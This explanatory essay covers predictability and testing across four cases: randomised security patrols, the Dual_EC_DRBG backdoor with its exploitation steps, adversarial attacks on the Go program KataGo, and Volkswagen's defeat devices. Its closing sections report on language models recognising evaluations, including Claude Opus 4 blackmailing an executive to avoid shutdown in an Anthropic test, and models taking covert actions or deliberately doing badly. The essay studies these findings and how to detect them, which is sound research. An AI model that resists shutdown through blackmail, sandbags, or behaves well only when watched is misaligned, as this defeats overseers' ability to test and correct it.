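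Perrault and colleagues also describe PROTECT, a related program for the US Coast Guard. The Coast Guard's own data showed that patrols became less predictable, as the program's designers intended. However, less predictable patrols do not always protect better, as the coin toss shows.

The Los Angeles airport police kept using ARMOR for ten years. They had strong reason to believe it was better than a repeating sequence, which any patient observer could exploit, but much less reason to trust any estimate of how many attacks it prevented.

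### Random number generators: the same seed gives the same output

A computer that draws a patrol schedule needs random numbers, and an attacker who could predict them could work out the schedule without an informer. Encryption depends on random numbers even more heavily. Programs use them as secret keys, and anyone who can predict a key can read the messages it protects.

Computers collect some physical randomness from unpredictable elements of the machine, but usually not enough. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the usual solution, a pseudorandom number generator. This is a fixed algorithm that stretches a short random input, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers. It stores an internal number called the state, which starts from the seed, and at each step it does two calculations:

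new state = f(old state)

output = g(new state)

Neither calculation involves chance, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. This lets programmers check a new version of a generator by giving it a known seed and comparing the output with a published example.

Anyone who has the seed can predict every output, but someone without it should guess the next bit, a 0 or a 1, correctly only half the time, even after seeing a million earlier bits. This requires g to be a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Otherwise an observer could work back from one output to the state and calculate every later output.

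### The hidden relation in Dual_EC_DRBG

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in a standard it published in June 2006. The design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for adding points on such a curve, and adding P to itself s times gives a point called sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly, but there is no known practical way to work out s from P and sP on the curves in the standard. If x(…) means the horizontal coordinate of a point, and s₀ is the initial state, the generator works like this:

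s₁ = x(s₀P), the new state

r₁ = x(s₁Q), the output

s₂ = x(s₁P), the next state

It then drops the first 16 bits of r₁ and releases the remaining 30 bytes.

On these curves there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Finding d from the two points is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have started from a secret number and calculated one point from the other. A person who knows d can predict the generator as follows:

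1. Take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the point s₁Q.
2. Multiply that point by d. Since the order of multiplication does not matter, d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
3. Take the horizontal coordinate of s₁P, which is the next state, s₂.
4. Use a little more output to rule out the wrong possibilities, then calculate every later output until the generator takes in fresh randomness.

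Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, tested this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (2007). They did not know the d that belonged to the official points, so they picked their own d and calculated a replacement for Q. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

An attacker can get bytes like these from ordinary web traffic. When a browser opens a secure connection, the server sends some random numbers openly and uses others to make secret keys. In 2014, a team that included Bernstein attacked four software libraries, again using replacement points. A cluster of 16 processors broke a connection that used one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in less than three seconds. Breaking a connection that used Microsoft's library took up to about three hours.

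How predictable the generator is therefore depends on the observer. Someone with only the published standard and a long record of past output could predict the next bit barely better than by guessing, while someone who also knew d could predict all later output from 32 bytes.

### From the first warnings to withdrawal

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, who was also working on the standard, where Q came from. Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". That private key is the secret number an attacker would need. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly.

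Two employees of the company Certicom had discovered the attack by January 2005. According to Kelsey, Ferguson also reported it that year to ANSI, the US standards institute, which was preparing its own version. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005. NIST followed in 2006, although two papers written that spring had shown that the generator's output was slightly biased.

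NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to. Products also had to use the official points to get government certification, so a company that generated its own to avoid the possible back door could not sell its product as certified.

Shumow and Ferguson made the problem public at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately building in a back door. They argued that people outside the project didn't know where Q came from and so couldn't tell whether the designer knew the secret number. That November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier brought the warning to a wider audience in *Wired* and recommended against using the generator at all.

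NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and it kept the generator in the standard. But users needed evidence that nobody could predict their keys, and a lack of evidence of wrongdoing did not provide it, especially as the relevant facts were classified.

Dozens of commercial libraries offered the generator, and BSAFE used it by default, though most cryptographers assumed that it was no longer in use. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters reported in December that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator BSAFE's default.

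NIST advised against using the generator as soon as the September reports appeared. In April 2014, NIST (2014) announced that it had removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The removal was final by August 2015, when Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) described the revised standard in a NIST bulletin. NIST still recommended the other three generators.

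Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had no objection if others used different points. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the NSA has never publicly explained the certification rule, the instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA Security. Nobody has published the secret number, so the public case that the NSA has it rests on documents and circumstances.

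### Why statistical tests could not settle the matter

Statistical tests can expose a bad random number generator by finding patterns in its output, such as too many ones or too many long runs of the same bit. The bias in Dual_EC_DRBG was a fault of this kind, but Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, thought it too small to make the generator unusable. He treated the back door as a separate and much worse problem.

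No test of the output could have detected the back door. If two designers used the same secret number to calculate P and Q, and one then destroyed the number while the other kept it, their generators would be identical. They would give the same output for every seed, so they would get the same result on any statistical test. Yet only the designer who kept the number could predict the output. Testing more output would not help, because the difference is in what the designers know.

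The digits of π are a simpler example of the same thing. They pass the usual tests for randomness, but anyone who recognises them can look up the next one.

In NIST's manual for its test suite, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) warned that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use or replace cryptanalysis, the study of how an attacker might break a system. NIST (2022) decided to revise the manual and to explicitly reject using the suite to assess cryptographic generators.

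Users needed evidence about where the points came from. The designers could have derived Q by a published procedure that left no room for a secret number and that anyone could repeat. NIST could have done this itself and recommended the new Q in place of the NSA's. Shumow and Ferguson proposed a fresh random Q for each copy of the generator, so that a secret number that worked against one copy would not work against the others. They also suggested dropping about half the bits of each output. On the smallest curve in the standard, even an attacker who knew d would then have had about 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try for each block, far too many for any computer, instead of 65,536.

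## Go programs: unpredictable moves, predictable results, and hidden weaknesses

A strong Go program is hard to predict mainly because it finds good moves that observers would miss, whereas security patrols are hard to predict because their designers make them random. Observers can still often confidently predict that the program will win.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. Each player tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

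### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and Lee spent 15 minutes on his reply, according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017). Google DeepMind puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000.

That figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations, as Google Arts & Culture explains, and it estimates how likely a *human player* was to choose the move. AlphaGo could make such estimates because it had first learned from thousands of expert games. AlphaGo itself was probably much more likely to play the move. An engineer running a second copy of the program from the same position would have had a good chance of seeing move 37 in advance, but not a certainty, because this kind of program searches partly at random.

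### Why weaker players cannot predict every move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gives a general reason for such surprises in *Vingean uncertainty*. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's move in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, must therefore fail to predict some of its moves.

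The argument applies to people who predict without help. Someone who runs a copy of the program can predict its moves, but the copy computes them. The argument is also consistent with good partial forecasts. Many moves in a game are obvious, and a weak player might predict 95% of them and still lose every game because of the other 5%.

Nor does the argument work in reverse. A beginner also plays moves that no expert would predict, and loses.

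### How the Elo formula forecasts results

Forecasting the winner takes much less knowledge. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player a rating based on past results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so in a game without draws E is the probability that A wins.

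For a realistic gap, take KataGo, an open-source Go program that is stronger than AlphaGo was in 2016. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, mention new versions of KataGo that might be up to 150 points stronger than the one they studied. With a gap of 150 points,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.375)) = 1 / (1 + 0.42) ≈ 0.70

An observer who knows the two ratings but nothing about Go can predict that the stronger version will win, and she will be right in about 70% of games. If the games are independent, she can also predict that it will win 60 to 80 of 100 games, with about a 98% chance of being right.

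The formula assumes that a single number describes each player. If A is 150 points above B, and B is 150 points above C, then A is 300 points above C and should win about 85% of their games. But no set of ratings can describe three players if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

### Vingean uncertainty and its conditions

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being confident of what it will achieve. He named it after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The website Arbital quotes Vinge's account of proposing a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

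This confidence is justified only if the observer knows what result the system is built to produce. Deep Blue's programmers knew this because they understood the criterion it used to choose moves. The observer also needs evidence that the system can achieve that result against the opposition it will meet. For a game program, the evidence is usually its record. AlphaGo's 4–1 win was weak evidence by itself, since a player facing an equally good opponent would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time.

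Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, uses AlphaGo's surprising move to show why such systems are hard to trust. People cannot foresee all of AlphaGo's moves, or infer its reasons as they would another person's. The problem is more serious for weapons than for board games. Even so, a long record of wins can justify confidence in a system, provided future opponents resemble past ones.

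### The attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when an opponent is unlike past ones. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. The version they attacked had learned from about 57 million games against itself.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It could query a frozen copy of KataGo's neural network for the moves it rated highly in any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings. The adversary used this output to predict KataGo's replies when planning its own moves. An opponent with perfect predictions could have copied KataGo's play and won about half the games. The adversary won far more by searching for positions that KataGo handled badly.

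The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the training against KataGo with this rule in place, and the new adversary found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. Its estimates were badly calibrated in the games where a warning would have been useful.

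Searching further ahead helped KataGo only partly. Programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of possible continuations the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

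The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat. By the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of about 620 points, so a rating based only on those games would place the adversary far above KataGo, a superhuman program.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the method against several other leading programs.

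### How well the defences held

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version, even though that version used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

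Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first, they trained an attacker and KataGo against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program using a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was causing the weakness. The table gives results for the ring attack, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

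| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on rings | 97.3% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024, more of the same training | – | 56% (65,536 visits) |
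| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | – | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| New program with a transformer | – | 78% (65,536 visits) |

These rates are not a fair way to rank the defences, because the researchers trained a different attacker for each row, and a better attacker might win more often. The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

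Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, the "gift attack". KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits and worked less well when KataGo searched further.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack is easy, but defending against an attacker who can adapt is much harder. Because the transformer had the same weakness, they suspect self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions where it is weak. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

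Later work on other games gives limited support to that idea. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training with several opponents made programs for the fighting game *Street Fighter* harder to exploit, but a newly trained attacker still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) studies a card game and finds that programs that were closely matched when they played each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. That result comes from a single run for each program, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

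### A human victory in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a handicap of two extra stones. He had put his chance of beating it at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). The broadcast's computer evaluation showed a 99% chance of him winning at the start.

The two forecasts probably differed because they were based on different assumptions about the players. KataGo learns to estimate winning chances by playing against itself, so its estimates are in effect for games in which both sides play equally well from then on. Shin had to allow for his own mistakes, and he lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%.

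Shin had studied KataGo for months, but press accounts describe ordinary strong play rather than a ring attack. In the second game he chose a long, familiar opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board. This left KataGo fewer ways to vary the game, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Many experts had thought even one win would be a success. Three games are too few to show that those experts misjudged the gap between Shin and KataGo, and Shin told The Korea Times that he could not confidently claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

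### Confidence against which opponents?

Before the attacks, KataGo's users had good evidence of its strength. It had beaten other leading programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these weaknesses. That record was, and still is, a good reason to expect KataGo to beat its next ordinary opponent.

The record did not justify confidence that the program would beat someone searching for a weakness, because such a person does not choose positions at random. Suppose a fatal position comes up in one ordinary game out of 100,000. A tester who plays 1,000 ordinary games has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but an attacker who knows about it can aim for it in every game. In a simple patrol game, mathematicians can prove a limit on what any attacker can gain. Go has too many positions for anyone to calculate such a limit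 for KataGo, so its users have to rely on attempts to beat it. A failed attempt shows only that one attacker, with a certain amount of computing power, did not succeed.

A user could reasonably accept a known weakness if the harm it can do is limited. Someone who studies Go with KataGo is not trying to trap it, can learn to distrust its judgement of large rings, and risks little more than some bad advice. The weakness would matter much more in an online tournament with prize money, where opponents would have a reason to exploit it.

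The reply is also stronger if it relies on the harm being limited than if it relies on knowing every weakness. Researchers found the gift attack after KataGo's developers had spent a year training it against rings, and there may be other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or driverless vehicles could have dire consequences.

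## Volkswagen diesels and language models that recognise a test

KataGo's weakness went unnoticed because ordinary opponents did not look for it. A test can also miss a fault because the machine behaves differently during the test than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to recognise a test and change how the car ran. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also recognise some tests, although nobody programmed them to.

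### How the engine software detected a test

US regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car stands still while its wheels turn on rollers. The driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The standard city test, FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 mph. Because the pattern is published, any laboratory can repeat the test, but carmakers also know exactly what a test looks like.

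Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's method from engine software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The software treated each drive as a possible test until something ruled that out:

1. When the engine started, the software turned test mode on if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hPa, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any start met these conditions.
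2. The software then tracked how far the car had travelled at each moment. For each official test it stored an upper and a lower limit on that distance. A car that strayed outside the limits had ruled out that test for the rest of the drive.
3. Some later versions also used the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Turning it more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out several of the stored tests.
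4. Once the drive had ruled out every stored test, the software switched the engine to its road settings.

Two other triggers, based on the accelerator and the number of engine revolutions, could end test mode. The earliest software Contag and colleagues found with stored distance limits dates from May 2007. Later versions had seven sets of limits, then ten.

If the software mistook a test for an ordinary drive, the car would fail the test. No regulator would object to the opposite mistake, which made the car run cleanly for longer than Volkswagen wanted. But Volkswagen's engineers came to think that the cars were spending too long in test mode and that the extra stress was damaging the exhaust systems. According to DieselNet's account of the criminal case, in 2014 they made the cars start in "street mode" and switch to "dyno mode" when they recognised a test.

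Test mode changed the fuel injection and could send more exhaust gas back into the engine. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, but it produces more soot, which clogs the car's particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that the filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000. Using test mode on every drive would have worn the filter out even sooner.

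Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, wrote the code, and that Volkswagen enabled it and chose the settings, including the distance limits that matched the official tests.

### The road study that exposed the cars

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to study the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, calling the cars Vehicles A, B and C. The university later identified the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

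Vehicles A and B had the same 2-litre engine but different equipment for removing NOx. A used a trap that stores the gas and periodically cleans itself, and B injected urea into the exhaust. C had a 3-litre engine and also used urea. The researchers scanned all three for fault codes, found none, and drove them with portable measuring equipment on board.

The table gives average NOx emissions as multiples of the US limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre, calculated from the study's figures. A dash means the researchers did not run that test.

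| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Los Angeles, highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles, city streets | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| San Diego, city streets | 34 | 16 | – |
| San Francisco, city streets | – | 19 | 1.2 |

The researchers also drove Vehicle B nearly 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

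Faulty equipment could not explain differences this large. When the researchers ran the portable equipment alongside laboratory instruments on Vehicle B, the two NOx readings for FTP-75 differed by less than 20%. Cold engines emit more NOx, but they could not explain the differences either, because the road tests began with warm engines and the laboratory test includes a cold start.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that Vehicle B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might inject less urea so that drivers could refill the tank less often. They took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that A and B were "operating as intended", and they limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

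The study led regulators to question Volkswagen for more than a year. According to the opening statements in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2016), Volkswagen blamed technical issues and unexpected driving conditions, then recalled nearly half a million cars in December 2014. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still exceeded the limit. In July 2015, California and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to approve the next year's diesels without an explanation, and Volkswagen eventually admitted what the software did.

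The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency found that the software turned on the full emission controls only during tests, and that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving. About 482,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide had the software. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felony charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*.

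### Was confidence in the cars ever justified?

In the laboratory the cars were both consistent and predictable. Vehicle B averaged 0.016 grams per kilometre over three runs of FTP-75, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A regulator who had seen the first two results could have forecast the third closely, but she would have been wrong by a factor of about 20 or more if she had used them to forecast emissions on the streets of Los Angeles. An engineer who knew the software could have forecast a large increase on the road. The software responded differently there because its inputs were different, but it was probably just as consistent.

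The regulators had good evidence that the cars met the limit on the official test. They also had the manufacturer's signed application. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Department of Justice, this application had to describe and justify every device that adjusted the emission controls. A regulator could reasonably have thought that a large company would not risk lying in such a document.

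But that was a reason to trust the company, and the laboratory results did not strengthen that reason. US law already used the term "defeat device" for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal use without an accepted reason, and regulators had seen one before. Contag and colleagues describe Cadillacs from the early 1990s that ran with a richer fuel mixture and exceeded the carbon monoxide limit when the air conditioning was on. Official tests at the time required it to be off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

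There was therefore less reason than it seemed to be confident that the cars would be clean on the road. Ordinary buyers could hardly be blamed for their confidence, since they could not measure the exhaust and had reason to assume that the EPA had checked. The EPA had less excuse, because it knew that defeat devices existed and that its standard test could not reveal a well-designed one. However, US rules did not require road tests for cars of this kind, and the portable equipment for such tests was regularly used only on heavy vehicles.

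### Bayes' rule and tests that both kinds of system pass

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change someone's confidence. Suppose a system is either good, meaning that it behaves as well in use as in tests, or test-recognising, meaning that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if test-recognising ÷ chance of the result if good)

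The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If the result is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Take an owner who thinks there is a 10% chance that her system is test-recognising, which is odds of 1 to 9. Both kinds always pass an announced test. After a pass, the probability that the system is test-recognising is

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

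This is the probability she started with, and it would be the same after a hundred passes. It would also be the same if both kinds passed only 80% of the time, because the ratio would still be 1.

Now suppose she adds an unannounced check, which a good system always passes and a test-recognising one fails half the time. If her system passes, the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

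One unannounced check has nearly halved her doubt, which a hundred announced tests could not reduce at all.

| Result | Probability that the system is test-recognising |
|---|---|
| No tests yet | 10% |
| Passes 100 announced tests | 10% |
| Passes one unannounced check | 5.3% |
| Passes four unannounced checks | 0.7% |
| Fails an unannounced check | 100% |

The 0.7% figure depends on each check having an independent chance of catching the system, and the checks may not be independent. Perhaps half of all test-recognising systems always detect this kind of check and the other half never do. The first check would then rule out the half that never detect it, and the probability would stay at 5.3% however often she repeated the check. She would need a different kind of check to reduce it further.

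The certainty after a failure also depends on the simplifying assumption that good systems never fail. In practice they sometimes do, and if a good system fails 2% of unannounced checks, a failure raises the probability that the system is bad to about 74%.

Announced tests are still useful for finding systems that are plainly faulty. Suppose the owner starts with an 80% chance that her system is good, a 10% chance that it is test-recognising and a 10% chance that it is plainly faulty and passes only one test in five. After three passes, the chance that it is plainly faulty falls to about 0.1%, but the chance that it is test-recognising rises to 11%, along with a rise to 89% in the chance that it is good. More announced tests will not change the ratio between those last two chances.

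The road study worked like an unannounced check because the software was not built to recognise it. But a high reading on the road, such as Vehicle C's of almost ten times the limit in the hills, did not prove that a car had a defeat device. The University of Michigan reports that after the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. These cars emitted more than six times the limit on average, and their makers claimed legal exemptions for the devices responsible. The readings were strong evidence that laboratory results did not hold on the road, but regulators needed repeated tests and Volkswagen's admission to establish why.

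### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking the model, by reading what it writes, or by examining the numbers inside it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models estimate how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. If someone picks one test and one real conversation at random, the model rates the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats.

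These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model that can do this may never do it unprompted during its normal work. Developers therefore also look for unprompted remarks about being tested. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In one exchange it wrote to the tester, "I think you're testing me".

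Counting remarks can miss cases, because a model may process a test differently without writing anything about it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.3, a Meta model whose internal activity researchers can examine. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to use that activity to separate test prompts from real ones. The probe succeeded, so the activity contained information about the difference. This does not show that the model used the information when it produced its answer.

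### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed each model in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut the model down and the model could blackmail him. In one version, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test.

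A run without blackmail is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use if it had written that it was in a test. But the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, a model that had already started reasoning towards blackmail might have been more likely to call the situation real. To find out whether awareness causes better behaviour, researchers have to change the model's awareness directly.

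Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, did this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

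The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so the researchers checked whether this suspicion explained the improvement. They altered the reasoning to make a model treat the situation as a test or as real, then let it continue. Covert actions became less common when the model treated the situation as a test and more common when it did not. The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested might account for part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%, but they could not say how much.

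Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with artificial or suspicious situations and suppressed them while the model took the safety tests. The model behaved badly more often in some of these runs. Anthropic still judged it better behaved than its predecessors, so recognising tests probably explained only some of its good results.

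By early 2026 the problem had begun to limit what outside testers could conclude. Apollo Research briefly tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour but saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) without substantial further experiments. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which test results are weak evidence of alignment when an aligned model and a misaligned one that recognises the test would produce much the same results.

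### How the models differ from the cars

Volkswagen's software contained explicit rules for detecting a test, and people at the company chose the settings that changed the engine's behaviour. No engineer at an AI company wrote an equivalent rule. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, and then from exercises in which developers reward good answers. Many of these exercises resemble tests. A model may therefore learn to recognise features of a test and behave especially well when they are present, without anyone intending it.

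Whether a company planned the difference or training produced it by accident affects who is to blame, but not how informative the test results are. The likelihood ratio depends only on how often each kind of system passes.

A system can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. A car that detected a test but kept the same engine settings would have been harmless, and a model can remark that a question looks artificial and still answer it as it would for anyone. A 13% rate of such remarks therefore does not mean that 13% of the results are misleading. The experiments that add or suppress awareness are more useful than counts of remarks because they measure the change in behaviour.

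Mistaking real use for a test also has different consequences in the two cases. When Volkswagen's software misclassified an ordinary drive as a test, the car ran more cleanly, but the company's engineers came to believe that this put extra stress on the exhaust system. If a language model mistakes a real situation for an exercise, it may do something damaging because it treats the consequences as fictional, so training a model to assume that every situation is a test would not reliably make it safe.

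### Realistic tests, monitoring and internal inspection

More realistic tests make it harder for a system to behave well only when it is being tested. After the Volkswagen notice, the EPA told carmakers that it would add evaluations designed to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in a car's emission controls by testing the vehicle. Testers can keep most of the standard procedure and change a detail, such as the route or the order of the speeds, that should have little effect on a clean car's emissions. If emissions rise sharply, testers then need to find out why.

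AI developers can make tests out of real conversations. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers took past conversations with users, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. The model had few clues that this was a test, because almost everything it read came from real use. The method works less well for dangerous tasks that ordinary users rarely request, or for agents whose actions would affect real accounts and files.

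A realistic test can also lose its value once its details become known. Volkswagen's developers increased the number of test profiles stored in the software from zero to ten over time. Language models may learn about published tests from their training data, so testers need to keep some tests private and replace them regularly.

Monitoring in use avoids the problem of imitation, because the situation is real. It means measuring cars' exhaust on ordinary roads and checking samples of language models' actual conversations and actions, including for signs that a model has cheated on its task. But harm may occur before anyone notices it. Monitoring also requires a way to recognise bad behaviour, which is easier for NOx than for a subtly misleading answer. Rare failures may take a very large amount of ordinary operation to appear.

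Inspecting a system's internals could in principle reveal a hidden switch without triggering it. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched engine software for code comparing a car's progress with known emissions tests. It found possible defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions. Volkswagen could hardly have dismissed such a match as coincidence, because the stored limits closely followed the official tests.

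However, their program could find only the kind of device it was designed to find. When the researchers examined software for the Fiat 500X, they found nothing like Volkswagen's code. Reading the documents by hand, they found a timer that reduced how often the car cleaned its NOx trap once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test lasts. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test. A timer arguably does not detect one, but this timer had much the same effect as code that does.

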